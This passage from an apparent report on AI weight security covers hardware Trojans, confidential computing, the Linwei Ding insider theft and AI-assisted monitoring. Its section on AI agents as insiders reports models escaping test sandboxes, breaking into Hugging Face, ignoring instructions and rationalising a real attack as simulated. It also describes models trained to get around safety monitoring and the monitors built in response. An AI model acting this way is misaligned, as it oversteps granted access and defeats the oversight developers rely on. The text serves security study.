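The newer method found every change, but the red team hadn't chosen the hardest changes to detect. Dorschel and colleagues discovered that some cells with opposite functions look the same from behind, so better image analysis can't tell them apart. The 28-nanometer chip had five such pairs with identical patterns of vias. In a simulated design for a small processor, swapping two cells disabled the check on which programs may reach protected memory.

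If the designers act in time, they can make any swap visible by telling their software not to use the nine cell types in those pairs. In the 28-nanometer design, this made the chip only 0.013 percent larger and raised its power use by only 0.022 percent. A developer that buys finished accelerators can only ask the maker to do this.

The inspected area of a test chip was about two square millimeters. Nvidia's Blackwell, a current accelerator, has two pieces of silicon of roughly 800 square millimeters each, for a total area about 800 times as large. It also comes from a much newer generation with far smaller parts. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as parts shrink, though they studied only four chips.

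AI labor would help most with sorting false alarms. If an accelerator has a billion standard cells, an inspection would produce about 330,000 false alarms at the 2023 rate of about one per 3,000 cells. A person who spent a minute on each would need 5,500 hours, while AI agents could sort them in a day. The comparison already runs on a laptop, and for the 28-nanometer chip it took about a day of computing and two to four hours of a person's time. The slow part is preparing and photographing the chip, and an accelerator would need at least hundreds of thousands of images.

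Electrical tests can check a chip without destroying it, for instance by comparing its power use with that of a trusted chip. But according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), such tests typically miss changes smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. A Trojan of 50,000 cells could therefore go unnoticed in a chip with a billion cells, and the Trojan in the processor example needed only two cells.

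### What a clean sample can show

The inspection destroys the chip, so a developer can only inspect a sample, and a clean sample doesn't prove that the rest of the shipment is clean. A state that opened one crate in transit may have altered only a few chips out of thousands.

Random sampling still gives the developer some protection. If a fraction *f* of the chips carries a change and the developer inspects *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is about

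1 − (1 − f)^n

For a shipment of 10,000 chips and a sample of 300, this gives:

| Altered chips in the shipment | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 95% |
| All 10,000 | 100% |

Sampling therefore works well against a change in the design or the masks. Such a change affects every chip made from them, so inspecting one chip would be enough if the inspection can detect the change. Sampling works badly against tampering during shipping, which can affect a single chip. If one chip in a batch of 10,000 had been altered, the developer would have to destroy 9,500 to have a 95 percent chance of catching it.

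These figures hold only if inspectors always recognize an altered chip. If they recognized half of them, the chance of catching one when 100 are altered would fall from 95 to about 78 percent. If the change used look-alike cells, the chance would be zero no matter how many chips the developer opened.

The developer also has to choose the sample, at random and after delivery, because a supplier that chooses the test units can send only good ones. A sample of 300 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $9 million, not including the cost of inspection.

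The protection from auditing chips depends on how many altered chips the attacker needs. A large model's weights are spread over many accelerators, so one altered chip would hold only part of them. But one might be enough to sabotage a training run or give the attacker a foothold in the network.

To catch tampering with a few units, a developer is better off quickly checking every unit. Staff can inspect seals and take X-rays of circuit boards, and software can compare each device's firmware with the approved version. AI agents could investigate every mismatch. But an altered device might falsely report that it runs the approved firmware, so the firmware check has to rely on a part of the device that the attacker hasn't altered.

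### The root of trust and confidential computing

A chip's root of trust is meant to ensure that the device runs only firmware signed by its maker. When the device starts, a program fixed in the silicon checks the maker's digital signature on the next program before letting it run, and that program checks the one after it. The root of trust also records a fingerprint of each program and signs the record with a key derived from a secret inside the chip. The signed record is called an attestation. A developer can keep its weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to chips whose attestation matches the approved firmware.

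Attestation shows what a chip was running when it started, but the weights also need protection while the chip uses them. Confidential computing protects them by using the hardware to shut out other software on the same machine, including the server owner's. On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators, it also encrypts data moving between the main processor and the accelerator, according to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026).

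But the weights in the accelerator's own memory aren't encrypted. The chip controls which programs may read them, but someone with physical access to the memory might bypass that control. Encrypting the memory would slow every calculation, because the chip reads the weights constantly. Jain and colleagues put the delay from confidential computing at roughly 10 to 20 percent even without memory encryption, and say most services don't use confidential computing.

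Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell relies on the server's main processor both to check its code and to protect its memory. An attacker who broke into that processor's secure area could undo both protections, so the developer has to audit a second chip, often from a different company with its own firmware and suppliers. The SL5 draft cites a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, in which the accelerator protects its memory without trusting the main processor.

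Because makers of commercial accelerators leave physical attacks out of their threat models, the draft also calls for tamper protection around the processor cores and memory, where the weights have to be readable. A data center's guards and locked rooms can partly make up for missing tamper protection, but they can't protect a chip in a warehouse or on a truck.

Software can make a physical theft harder. CloakLM scatters the weights around the accelerator's memory, so a thief who copies the raw contents gets the pieces in the wrong order. Jain and colleagues report almost no loss of speed. They describe the aim as making theft more difficult rather than keeping the weights secret. A thief who controls the server's main software can still look up where each piece is. AI labor could help write and test defenses like this, since they need no change to the chip.

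### Special modules and open designs

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted gave hardware high priority. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among possible AI security projects and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. The module would be a specialized, tamper-resistant device for guarding weights.

A module with a single job could be much simpler than an accelerator, and AI agents could review all of its code, or even prove parts of it correct. Its makers could also design it without look-alike cells. But if the module only stored the weights, it would have to send them to an accelerator whenever the model ran, and a thief could steal them there. To prevent that, the module would have to either send the weights encrypted to an accelerator with its own strong protection or do the calculations itself, which would make it nearly as complicated as the accelerator.

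A developer can review an open design with its own AI agents without needing the maker's permission or files, and other buyers can check the result. Anyone can read the code of the three roots of trust in the Mjolnir study. Two of them, Caliptra (for data center chips) and OpenTitan (in Google's Chromebook laptops), are already in products. Three projects now run Mjolnir on proposed changes to their code, and it has scanned more than 800 changes in four months.

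Attackers can scan the same code, and a flaw they find in a chip's fixed circuits will stay in every unit already sold. For this reason, MacDonald and colleagues withheld the details of the new flaws they found. The review therefore helps most before the design goes to the foundry.

An open root of trust is only a small part of an accelerator, and the rest of the design usually stays secret. To check that the foundry built what the open code describes, the developer also needs the final layout, which often includes the foundry's confidential cell designs, and someone to examine the chip under a microscope.

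## Insider threats from staff and from AI agents

Audits of chips, firmware and code depend on the people who carry them out. An engineer can use access the company granted to approve a tampered update or copy the weights during a repair. AI agents that do the same work need much the same access. A company that uses AI agents for security therefore gets help monitoring its staff, but it has to monitor the agents too.

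### How a state gets someone inside

A state can recruit one of the developer's employees, usually with money, a job offer or an appeal to loyalty. It can coerce an employee, for instance by threatening relatives who live within its reach. It can also get its own operative hired, perhaps under a stolen identity, which is easier if the job is remote and nobody meets the new employee in person.

Background checks can miss recruited employees, coerced employees and impostors. A recruited employee may have had a clean record when hired. A coerced employee may have no debts or grievances and may want to stay loyal, so there is little to find. An impostor uses someone else's identity documents, so the check may turn up only that person's clean record. But all three have to get the data out after they are hired, which gives the company a chance to notice.

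### The theft at Google

A theft at Google shows how long that can take. Linwei Ding joined the company as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs AI chips in its data centers, which gave him access to confidential designs. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded Google's files to a personal cloud account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023. He copied the material into a notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those.

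The Wire China, which covered the trial, reports that Ding uploaded more than 14,000 pages and the government said 2,425 of them contained trade secrets. The secrets concerned Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Ding took know-how for building the machines that train and run models, and the charges didn't involve model weights.

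He had been in touch on and off with a recruiter in China since August 2020. In June 2022, a Beijing start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. He later founded his own company and presented it to investors in Beijing on November 24, 2023, while still working for Google. An intern scanned his badge to make it look as if he were in the office. Prosecutors said he had named a Google vice president as a reference, set up a fake email account in that man's name, and downloaded a voice changer the day before the reference call.

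On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files to another personal account, and Google's security staff noticed. Some of the files contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that he wanted to change jobs and take colleagues with him. When an investigator called him on December 8, Ding said he had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Around December 29, someone outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation. Google's staff then checked his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

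In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1, the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

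Ding's case doesn't show what a trained spy can do. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the documents to anyone, and his lawyers said they were notes for his own use. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," although Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes him at the sentencing calling it "systematic" and "brazen." Ding advertised his Google experience on a stage in Beijing, yet he kept his uploads hidden for more than a year and a half. A state-level attacker's recruit would probably be more careful.

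### What the usual controls did

Companies control insiders mainly with vetting, least access, two-person approval and activity logs.

Vetting checks a person's background before they get access. Google hired Ding three years before the first upload, so even a perfect check in 2019 would probably have found nothing. A later check that asked about outside jobs might have turned up his company, but it would have relied partly on his answers, and he lied to the investigator.

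Under least access, people can reach only what their jobs require. The US Department of Justice notes that Google gave access to the stolen designs only to staff whose work related to them, and Ding was one of those staff. Least access reduces the number of people who could steal something, but it can't stop theft by people who need access for their jobs.

Two-person approval requires a colleague to agree before a sensitive action goes ahead. Nevo illustrates the benefit with an example of 50 employees who each have a 2 percent chance of leaking. The chance that at least one would leak is about 64 percent, but the chance that at least two would is about 26 percent, and those two would still have to find each other. The rule works only if the colleague pays attention. It suits rare actions, such as moving a copy of the weights, but would be too burdensome for opening documents, which engineers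 do all day.

Google came closest to catching Ding with its activity logs. It recorded uploads to services such as Google Drive and compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. A login from China just after the same employee's badge was scanned in California should have raised an alert, but according to The Wire China, Google failed to flag the mismatch. A member of its security team also testified that the way Ding copied files removed the labels that its upload filter looked for. Google already had records of the uploads, but nobody examined them until staff had a reason to read his history, and then they found the uploads quickly.

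### A million actions a day

AI labor could change this because it makes examining records much cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer logs a million actions a day and that its software wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. That gives 1,000 false alarms a day. If an analyst needs 20 minutes for each, they take up

1,000 × 20 minutes ≈ 333 hours

which is a day's work for about 42 analysts. Now suppose that an AI reads every alarm first, along with its context, and passes on only 2 percent of the false ones. The analysts get 20 a day, which one person can handle.

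The AI will also dismiss some real alarms. If the software flags 80 percent of hostile acts and the AI passes on 90 percent of those, the share that reaches an analyst is

0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent

With 42 analysts and no AI, the detection rate would have been 80 percent. So the AI saves a great deal of labor but, used this way, makes detection slightly worse. To catch more hostile acts, the developer has to put some of the saved labor toward a more sensitive filter. Suppose this filter flags 95 percent of hostile acts but also 1 percent of harmless ones. The table compares the two filters and adds a case with six million uploads and downloads a day, the volume that Google's software records.

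| Setting | False alarms a day | Analysts without AI | Analysts with AI | Hostile acts that reach an analyst through the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million actions, ordinary filter | 1,000 | 42 | 1 | 72% |
| 1 million actions, sensitive filter | 10,000 | 417 | 8 or 9 | 86% |
| 6 million actions, ordinary filter | 6,000 | 250 | 5 | 72% |

Very few companies would hire 417 people to read alarms, so the sensitive filter is realistic only if AI reads them. A developer could also skip the filter and have an AI read everything. At the prices Bergman measured for checking typed commands, six million checks would cost about $3,500 to $77,000 a day, though checks with more context would cost more.

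An insider who takes files in many small batches gives the developer several chances to catch the theft, while one who copies the weights all at once gives it only one. If each of three uploads had an independent 72 percent chance of reaching an analyst, the chance that at least one did would be about 98 percent. But Ding used the same method repeatedly, and a detector that misses a method once will probably keep missing it, so the share of such thieves the developer ever catches may be closer to 72 percent.

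The catch rates in the example are invented, and the real ones are hard to estimate. Bergman's best model blocked 97.8 percent of harmful commands, but a harmful command often looks suspicious by itself, while uploading a PDF doesn't. To catch a thief like Ding, an AI has to judge ordinary actions by their context, such as the person's job, travel and earlier uploads. Real thefts are also too rare to test a system on, so a developer would have to stage some. If its system caught 36 of 50 staged thefts, the true catch rate could still be anywhere from roughly 58 to 83 percent, and a real spy may not behave like the colleagues who staged them.

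### After the alarm reaches a person

Analysts can get an alarm wrong too. If one hostile act happens each month in the example, an analyst sees more than 800 false alarms for every real one, and may come to assume that the next is also false. Anthropic has had a similar problem in training its models, where AI monitors flag faulty training environments (the practice tasks on which a model learns) and people decide whether to remove them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so the faulty tasks stayed in use for longer. If analysts in the example wrongly closed half of the real cases, the developer would catch 36 percent of hostile acts instead of 72 percent.

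A person did review Google's December alarm, but closed the case after questioning the right man, Ding. AI labor might help even more with investigating alarms than with sorting them, because an AI can run checks on every alarm that an analyst with 20 minutes per alarm doesn't have time for. On the day of the call, an AI could have listed every file Ding had ever sent to a personal account and compared his badge scans with his logins. It might also have found the article that a start-up program had published about his company two weeks earlier.

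It could also do most of this without alerting the suspect. Ding booked his one-way ticket less than a week after the call. According to the US Department of Justice, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer that month, less than two weeks before he resigned.

### Anthropic's plan to record its development work

The central, AI-searched records that Anthropic plans to have by January 1, 2027 would allow this kind of checking across all its critical development work. The goal was still on Anthropic's roadmap on October 19, 2026, but no update it had published by then reported progress.

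Some parts already exist. In August, Anthropic said it had extended its after-the-fact checks to most of the ways its staff use its strongest models as agents. It also said it could see more of the unexpected behavior on its servers in real time, and was automatically reviewing changes to infrastructure code before they took effect. These measures mostly concern agents and machines.

The plans for staff are vaguer. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists candidate security projects from February 2026, including a trial of continuous vetting for people in high-risk jobs and software that would flag unusual activity and adapt as people's work changed. A third project would have limited researchers to working with models through an interface that never gives them the weights. In April, Anthropic chose two other projects. It may be pursuing these three elsewhere, but it doesn't say so in that document.

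Late discovery was still useful in Ding's case because he kept his files in a personal account for months. But nobody can recall stolen weights, so reviewing records the next morning mainly helps prevent the next theft. The developer also needs controls that act immediately, such as a cap on outgoing data or an AI that can pause a command.

### Objections to watching everyone

Close monitoring intrudes on people's privacy. Ding used the same app for his work notes and his private notes, which included a summary of a self-help book and advice to himself on getting along with colleagues. An AI that read work laptops closely enough to catch him would also read other employees' private notes.

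One reply is that AI can reduce how much other people see. In the example, analysts open 20 cases a day instead of 1,000, and the company can restrict monitoring to the systems that hold weights and research. But the records still exist, and a manager could later search them to find out who had spoken to a journalist. The company would need to set written limits on searches, log every search, and let someone outside management inspect the log.

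Employees who resent a control may also weaken it. Ding's intern testified that after Google required people to return to the office, it was not uncommon for colleagues to scan badges for one another. She said Ding hadn't told her he was raising money in China. If staff see a badge rule as a nuisance, badge records become less reliable evidence.

Suspicion can also fall on people unfairly. The Wire China describes a series of prosecutions of US academics of Chinese origin during the first Trump administration, most of which failed. An AI trained on old spy cases might treat having family abroad as evidence of spying, and the industry depends on foreign engineers. The developer can have the AI judge only what people do, and check whether its false alarms fall more often on some groups than others. The developer also has to close most cases quietly, because twenty alarms a day add up to about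 5,000 in a working year, an average of one per employee at a company of 5,000.

The people who run the monitor are a harder problem. They can exempt themselves from it, or use it to read everyone else's work. The central records are also worth stealing, since they bring together many of the company's algorithmic insights. Two-person approval, records that the monitor's operators can't edit, and a separate team that checks the monitor's settings can all help. These measures make it much harder for one disloyal employee to act alone, but they do less against a state that has years to place two people inside the company.

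### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent with a login is an insider too, and agents already do much of the work inside the leading developers. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Claude writes over 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code, and the share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. Agents that do security work need especially broad access, because they have to read code to find its flaws and read logs to investigate alarms.

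A job offer in Beijing or a threat to their parents might sway employees but not AI agents, and a company can record every step an agent takes. But copies of a model share its weaknesses, so whatever misleads one copy may mislead thousands. An agent may also go past its limits to finish a task, without anyone recruiting it.

This happened several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, running without their usual safeguards during a test of hacking skill, had escaped their isolated environment. They broke into a database containing the test answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them online.

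The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records, and on July 30 it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These models were also being tested without safeguards, in an outside company's environment that had internet access by mistake. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* identifies the company as the Israeli start-up Irregular, which it says was also involved in incidents at OpenAI and Meta. In August, AISI reported unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a separate test in which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

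Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its three cases, according to a letter to the company from the office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress. As with Ding, the company had the records, and outside news prompted it to read them. Anthropic says it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts. Reading every transcript is a good use of AI labor, because if a model misbehaves in three of all its transcripts and the company reads a random tenth, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the three is only about 27 percent.

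None of these accounts describes a theft of weights, and Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute to the July 30 cases. But the accounts are relevant to how far a developer can trust AI security workers. The letter quotes Anthropic's finding that one model correctly recognized that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then convinced itself that they were simulated. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release tests "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." A developer that used similar tests to decide which agents could have broad access might have given it to the same models.

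### What the developers changed

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. It also withdrew the model that had posted its results from internal use. Transformer reports that an OpenAI researcher said the company had since improved the safeguards and brought the model back, but it gives no details of the changes.

Anthropic has described its changes more fully. It temporarily stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It then built an AI monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the monitor detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger isolation. It asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default and to check that the environment is sealed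 before each test.

Anthropic says most of its broader security work took place before July, although ITPro presents it as a response to the incidents. In early April, the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because its use of agents had outgrown its older methods of access control and monitoring. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs. Among other changes, Anthropic now blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and fewer human and automated accounts have standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

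If the 150 engineers stayed for two to three months, they put in roughly 25 to 38 person-years, which is a lot of human work for a company whose models write most of its code. Anthropic doesn't say how much AI labor it used alongside them, so the effort is weak evidence about what AI can do alone. But it suggests that hardening a company's systems still takes many people who know those systems.

To test where dangerous behavior comes from, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could score well by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked the developer's infrastructure and tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. A developer can therefore probably make its AI security workers safer by fixing training tasks that reward cheating,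 although Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause.

### Whether AI workers remove more access than they gain

Whether AI security workers increase insider risk depends on what access they get and what access human staff lose in return. The table gives four examples.

| Security work | What the AI needs | What people can give up |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code | Permission to read code and propose changes | Little, since engineers still need the code |
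| Sorting alarms | Permission to read logs | Analysts' access to most employees' records |
| Tightening permissions | A list of who uses what, and permission to propose rules | Access that they don't use |
| Running the servers that hold the weights | Full control of those servers | Administrators' logins |

The AI has direct access to the weights only when it runs the servers, which is the case Shlegeris calls trust displacement. In the other cases, a disloyal agent could still hide a flaw, ignore an alarm or propose a bad rule, but it would need someone or something else to steal the weights.

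For the servers, Nevo's 50 employees give a rough idea of the trade. Suppose AI agents take over so much of the work that only five people still need access, and that the agents themselves leak the weights with a chance of *q*, because they are misaligned or an attacker has taken them over. The chance that nothing leaks is then

0.98^5 × (1 − q) ≈ 0.90 × (1 − q)

With 50 people and no agents, it was 36 percent. The developer is better off as long as *q* is below about 60 percent. But if each employee has only a 0.1 percent chance of leaking, the limit falls to about 4 percent, and after the summer of 2026 it would be hard to show that *q* is lower than that. If the developer adds the agents without taking access away from anyone, the only benefit that offsets *q* is the attacks that the agents catch or prevent.

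Anthropic cut both human and automated accounts, which suggests that a developer can sometimes reduce one without increasing the other. Agents can manage more easily than people without standing access, which stays in place between jobs. An agent can request access for a single repair and lose it afterward, and the extra step takes seconds.

People who lose their logins may still have some access if they can give the agents instructions. Transformer warns that a malicious employee could get a well-behaved AI to hand its weights to a foreign government. Suppose the 45 employees without access can still make requests, and the agents go along with a disloyal employee 10 percent of the time. The chance of a leak is then about 17 percent, even if the agents never leak anything on their own. That compares with 10 percent if the agents always refuse such requests, and 64 percent when all 50 people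 had access.

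## What a state would gain by stealing weights

How much a developer should spend on stopping leaks, whether staff or AI agents do the work, depends on what a thief would gain. In letters to five American AI companies dated September 30, 2026, Congressman Ro Khanna wrote that China could wipe out the US lead in AI with a single click if it stole an advanced model's weights, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

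If he is right, weight theft is a strong candidate for the first risk to become a limiting constraint. But a state can also download slightly older models, copy a model's skills by using it as a customer, or find out how the developer built it, so it gains from stolen weights only what these other methods don't provide.

### The record of known thefts

According to Alper, malicious actors are known to have stolen model weights in only a few cases. The leaks that RAND counted by 2024 weren't necessarily thefts, because someone who had permission to hold a copy can leak it.

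Attackers have broken into AI companies since then. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face and reached internal datasets and login credentials, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. In October, criminals twice broke into Fireworks AI, which provides AI systems to more than 10,000 customers, the second time through a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, lists datasets and "other AI-related data" among what they reached, a phrase too vague to show whether they reached any weights. Neither article describes the theft of a leading developer's model.

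Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for details of their defenses. The companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters, and none appears to have answered publicly since.

The small number of known cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. A criminal gang may reveal a theft by demanding a ransom, but a state would want to keep it secret and could run the model on its own machines. Even if a Chinese model began to answer like an American one, people would probably assume its developer had trained it on the American model's outputs.

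Suppose someone believes there is a 30 percent chance that a state has already stolen a particular model, and that a theft would become public 20 percent of the time. If no theft of that model has become public, their estimate should fall only slightly:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26 percent

If thefts became public 90 percent of the time, the estimate would fall to about 4 percent. A developer that gets better at noticing thefts can therefore learn more from an absence of reported thefts.

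AI labor can help with this by searching old records. Hugging Face discovered its break-in after an AI model read its server logs and separated the real warning signs from routine activity. The company then used AI to study more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The commercial model it tried first blocked its questions because the model's safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. A frontier developer can avoid this problem by running its own model without the filters it applies to customers.

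### Models that anyone can download

Any state can at least use open-weight models. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that these models were about four months behind the best closed ones, at the short end of AISI's range for the lag on cyber tasks.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release as too dangerous. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. A state that stole Mythos Preview in April would therefore have had about five months' advantage in this skill. After that, it could have downloaded a similar model for free and removed the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth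 of computing.

The committees don't name the developer when describing this comparison, and American companies stand to benefit from alarm about Chinese rivals. The comparison also covers only one skill. The committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity, but a five-month gap is only slightly smaller.

The lag could also grow. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that China's government has considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If China restricted access, a state without leading AI companies would have to rely on older models and would gain more from theft.

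### Copying a model by using it

A state's companies can get closer to the frontier through distillation, which means training their own model on a leading model's answers and, if they can get it, its written reasoning. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) have taken billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, according to a joint warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about this.

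The companies reach the models through resellers known as "transfer stations," which hide where a request comes from. They share premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and their software switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

All this costs very little compared with a major spying operation. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $200,000. They would take up about 40 gigabytes, roughly a third the size of the shrunken weights in the earlier example. A cap on outgoing data wouldn't stop this, because the developer itself sends the answers to a paying customer.

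A thief with the weights avoids the limits that distillation puts on a copier. Distillation transfers the skills that show up in the model's answers, and the agencies list reasoning, coding, legal work and the ability to act as an agent. Distillation doesn't transfer skills that the copier never asks about, or answers that the developer's filters block. The copier also needs a capable model of its own to train, and it can't distill a model that the developer hasn't released.

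It is unclear how much distillation has helped. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They say it greatly shortens development but give no figure. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of its Kimi K3 model's ability came from distillation rather than the developers' own ingenuity.

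Some details in the warning are also inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong.

AI labor can help find the copiers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs that the agencies recommend watching for, such as accounts that run nonstop, new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, and groups of accounts that act in sync. A provider can then give suspected copiers less detailed reasoning or secretly switch them to a weaker model. But an honest company that runs agents around the clock may look much the same, and would get worse answers without knowing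 why.

Even imperfect detection is useful. If a copier needed ten billion tokens and could collect them in a month, blocking nine-tenths of its traffic would stretch that to ten months. By then, downloadable models would probably be better than the one it was copying. But a copier can split its requests among several American companies, so the agencies also want developers, cloud providers and resellers to share what they detect.

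Ordinary code review matters here too. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's service, reported by the security firm Xint, that let researchers move reasoning traces between models. The flaw could have made distillation cheaper.

### How fast a stolen copy ages

Suppose a state's best model is four months behind the developer's, and both sides improve at the same pace. On the day of the theft, the state gets a model four months better than its own. A month later its own models have improved by a month, so the copy is only three months better. After four months, the state has no more use for it. The copy's lead averages two months over those four months. A rough measure of its value multiplies the average lead by how long the lead lasts, where *L* is the state's lag in months:

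value = (L ÷ 2) × L = L² ÷ 2

Stealing the weights has a value of 8 when the state lags by four months and 72 when it lags by 12, so tripling the lag makes theft nine times as valuable.

If the developer used its model privately for two months before release, a four-month lag would become six months and the value would rise to 18. For a model already on sale, the formula overstates the gain, since a state can rent that model through false accounts. By stealing the weights, the state would mainly gain secrecy, freedom from the safeguards, and a copy that nobody else can switch off.

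Stolen weights are also worth less if the theft is slow. Under the 10-kilobyte-per-second cap in the earlier example, a thief needed 145 days to send out the shrunken weights.

| The state's lag | Value of an immediate theft | Value of a 145-day theft |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 0 |
| 6 months | 18 | 0.8 |
| 12 months | 72 | 26 |

If the state were four months behind, it would build an equally good model before it finished stealing the weights. A cap that delays the thief by a few months may therefore protect a developer with a narrow lead well enough, but a developer with a wide lead needs a lower cap or a better chance of catching the thief.

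The formula doesn't count harm that continues after the lead ends. A state could use a stolen model to find zero-days in the first week and keep them for years. It could also learn some of the techniques behind the model from the weights themselves, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

### The chips a thief needs

A stolen model is of little use without chips to run it, and how many a state needs depends on what it plans to do with the model. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, ten chips can hold the model. A few dozen, which any serious state can get, could run it for a team of hackers or intelligence analysts.

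Doing research with thousands of copies of a stolen model takes a lot of computing power. In comments that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. A thief could skip the training but would still need many chips for automated research. According to Transformer, OpenAI planned to use about eight times as much effective computing power for its automated research "intern" as DeepSeek has in total.

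A government could gather more chips than one company. Huawei expected to make 750,000 chips this year, so Liang's 200,000 would be about 27 percent of that output. Chinese companies may also get chips elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or located in Thailand. But a state that ran stolen weights on rented machines abroad would risk someone finding the weights.

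### A model that speeds up research

Theft matters most if the stolen model can do AI research, as in Aschenbrenner's scenario. Suppose a developer has a model that triples the speed of AI progress, as in Stein-Perlman's example, and a state is six months behind.

Without a theft, the state needs six months to build its own version. In that time the developer makes 18 months' worth of progress at the old pace, so the gap grows from six months' worth to 18. If the state steals the model on the first day and has enough chips, it also moves three times as fast, and the gap stays at six. The theft has saved it a year's worth of progress. In general,

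progress saved = (the thief's new speed − 1) × L

where the speed is a multiple of the old pace. If a shortage of chips held the thief to one and a half times the old pace, it would save only three months' worth.

Gekker and colleagues warn that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage." That looks exaggerated if the lead is four to six months and research moves at its ordinary speed. But if the state is 12 months behind, it has plenty of chips, and the model triples the speed of its research, the formula gives two years. The state may not triple its speed at once, because its researchers have to learn to use the model and connect it to their own systems. But each improvement could speed up the next, which the example ignores.

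The case for weight theft as the first risk to bind depends mostly on conditions that a developer's next model could create. While a developer is privately using a model that speeds up research, a state can't distill or download it, and each month of delay sets the state back further.

### Insights last longer than a model

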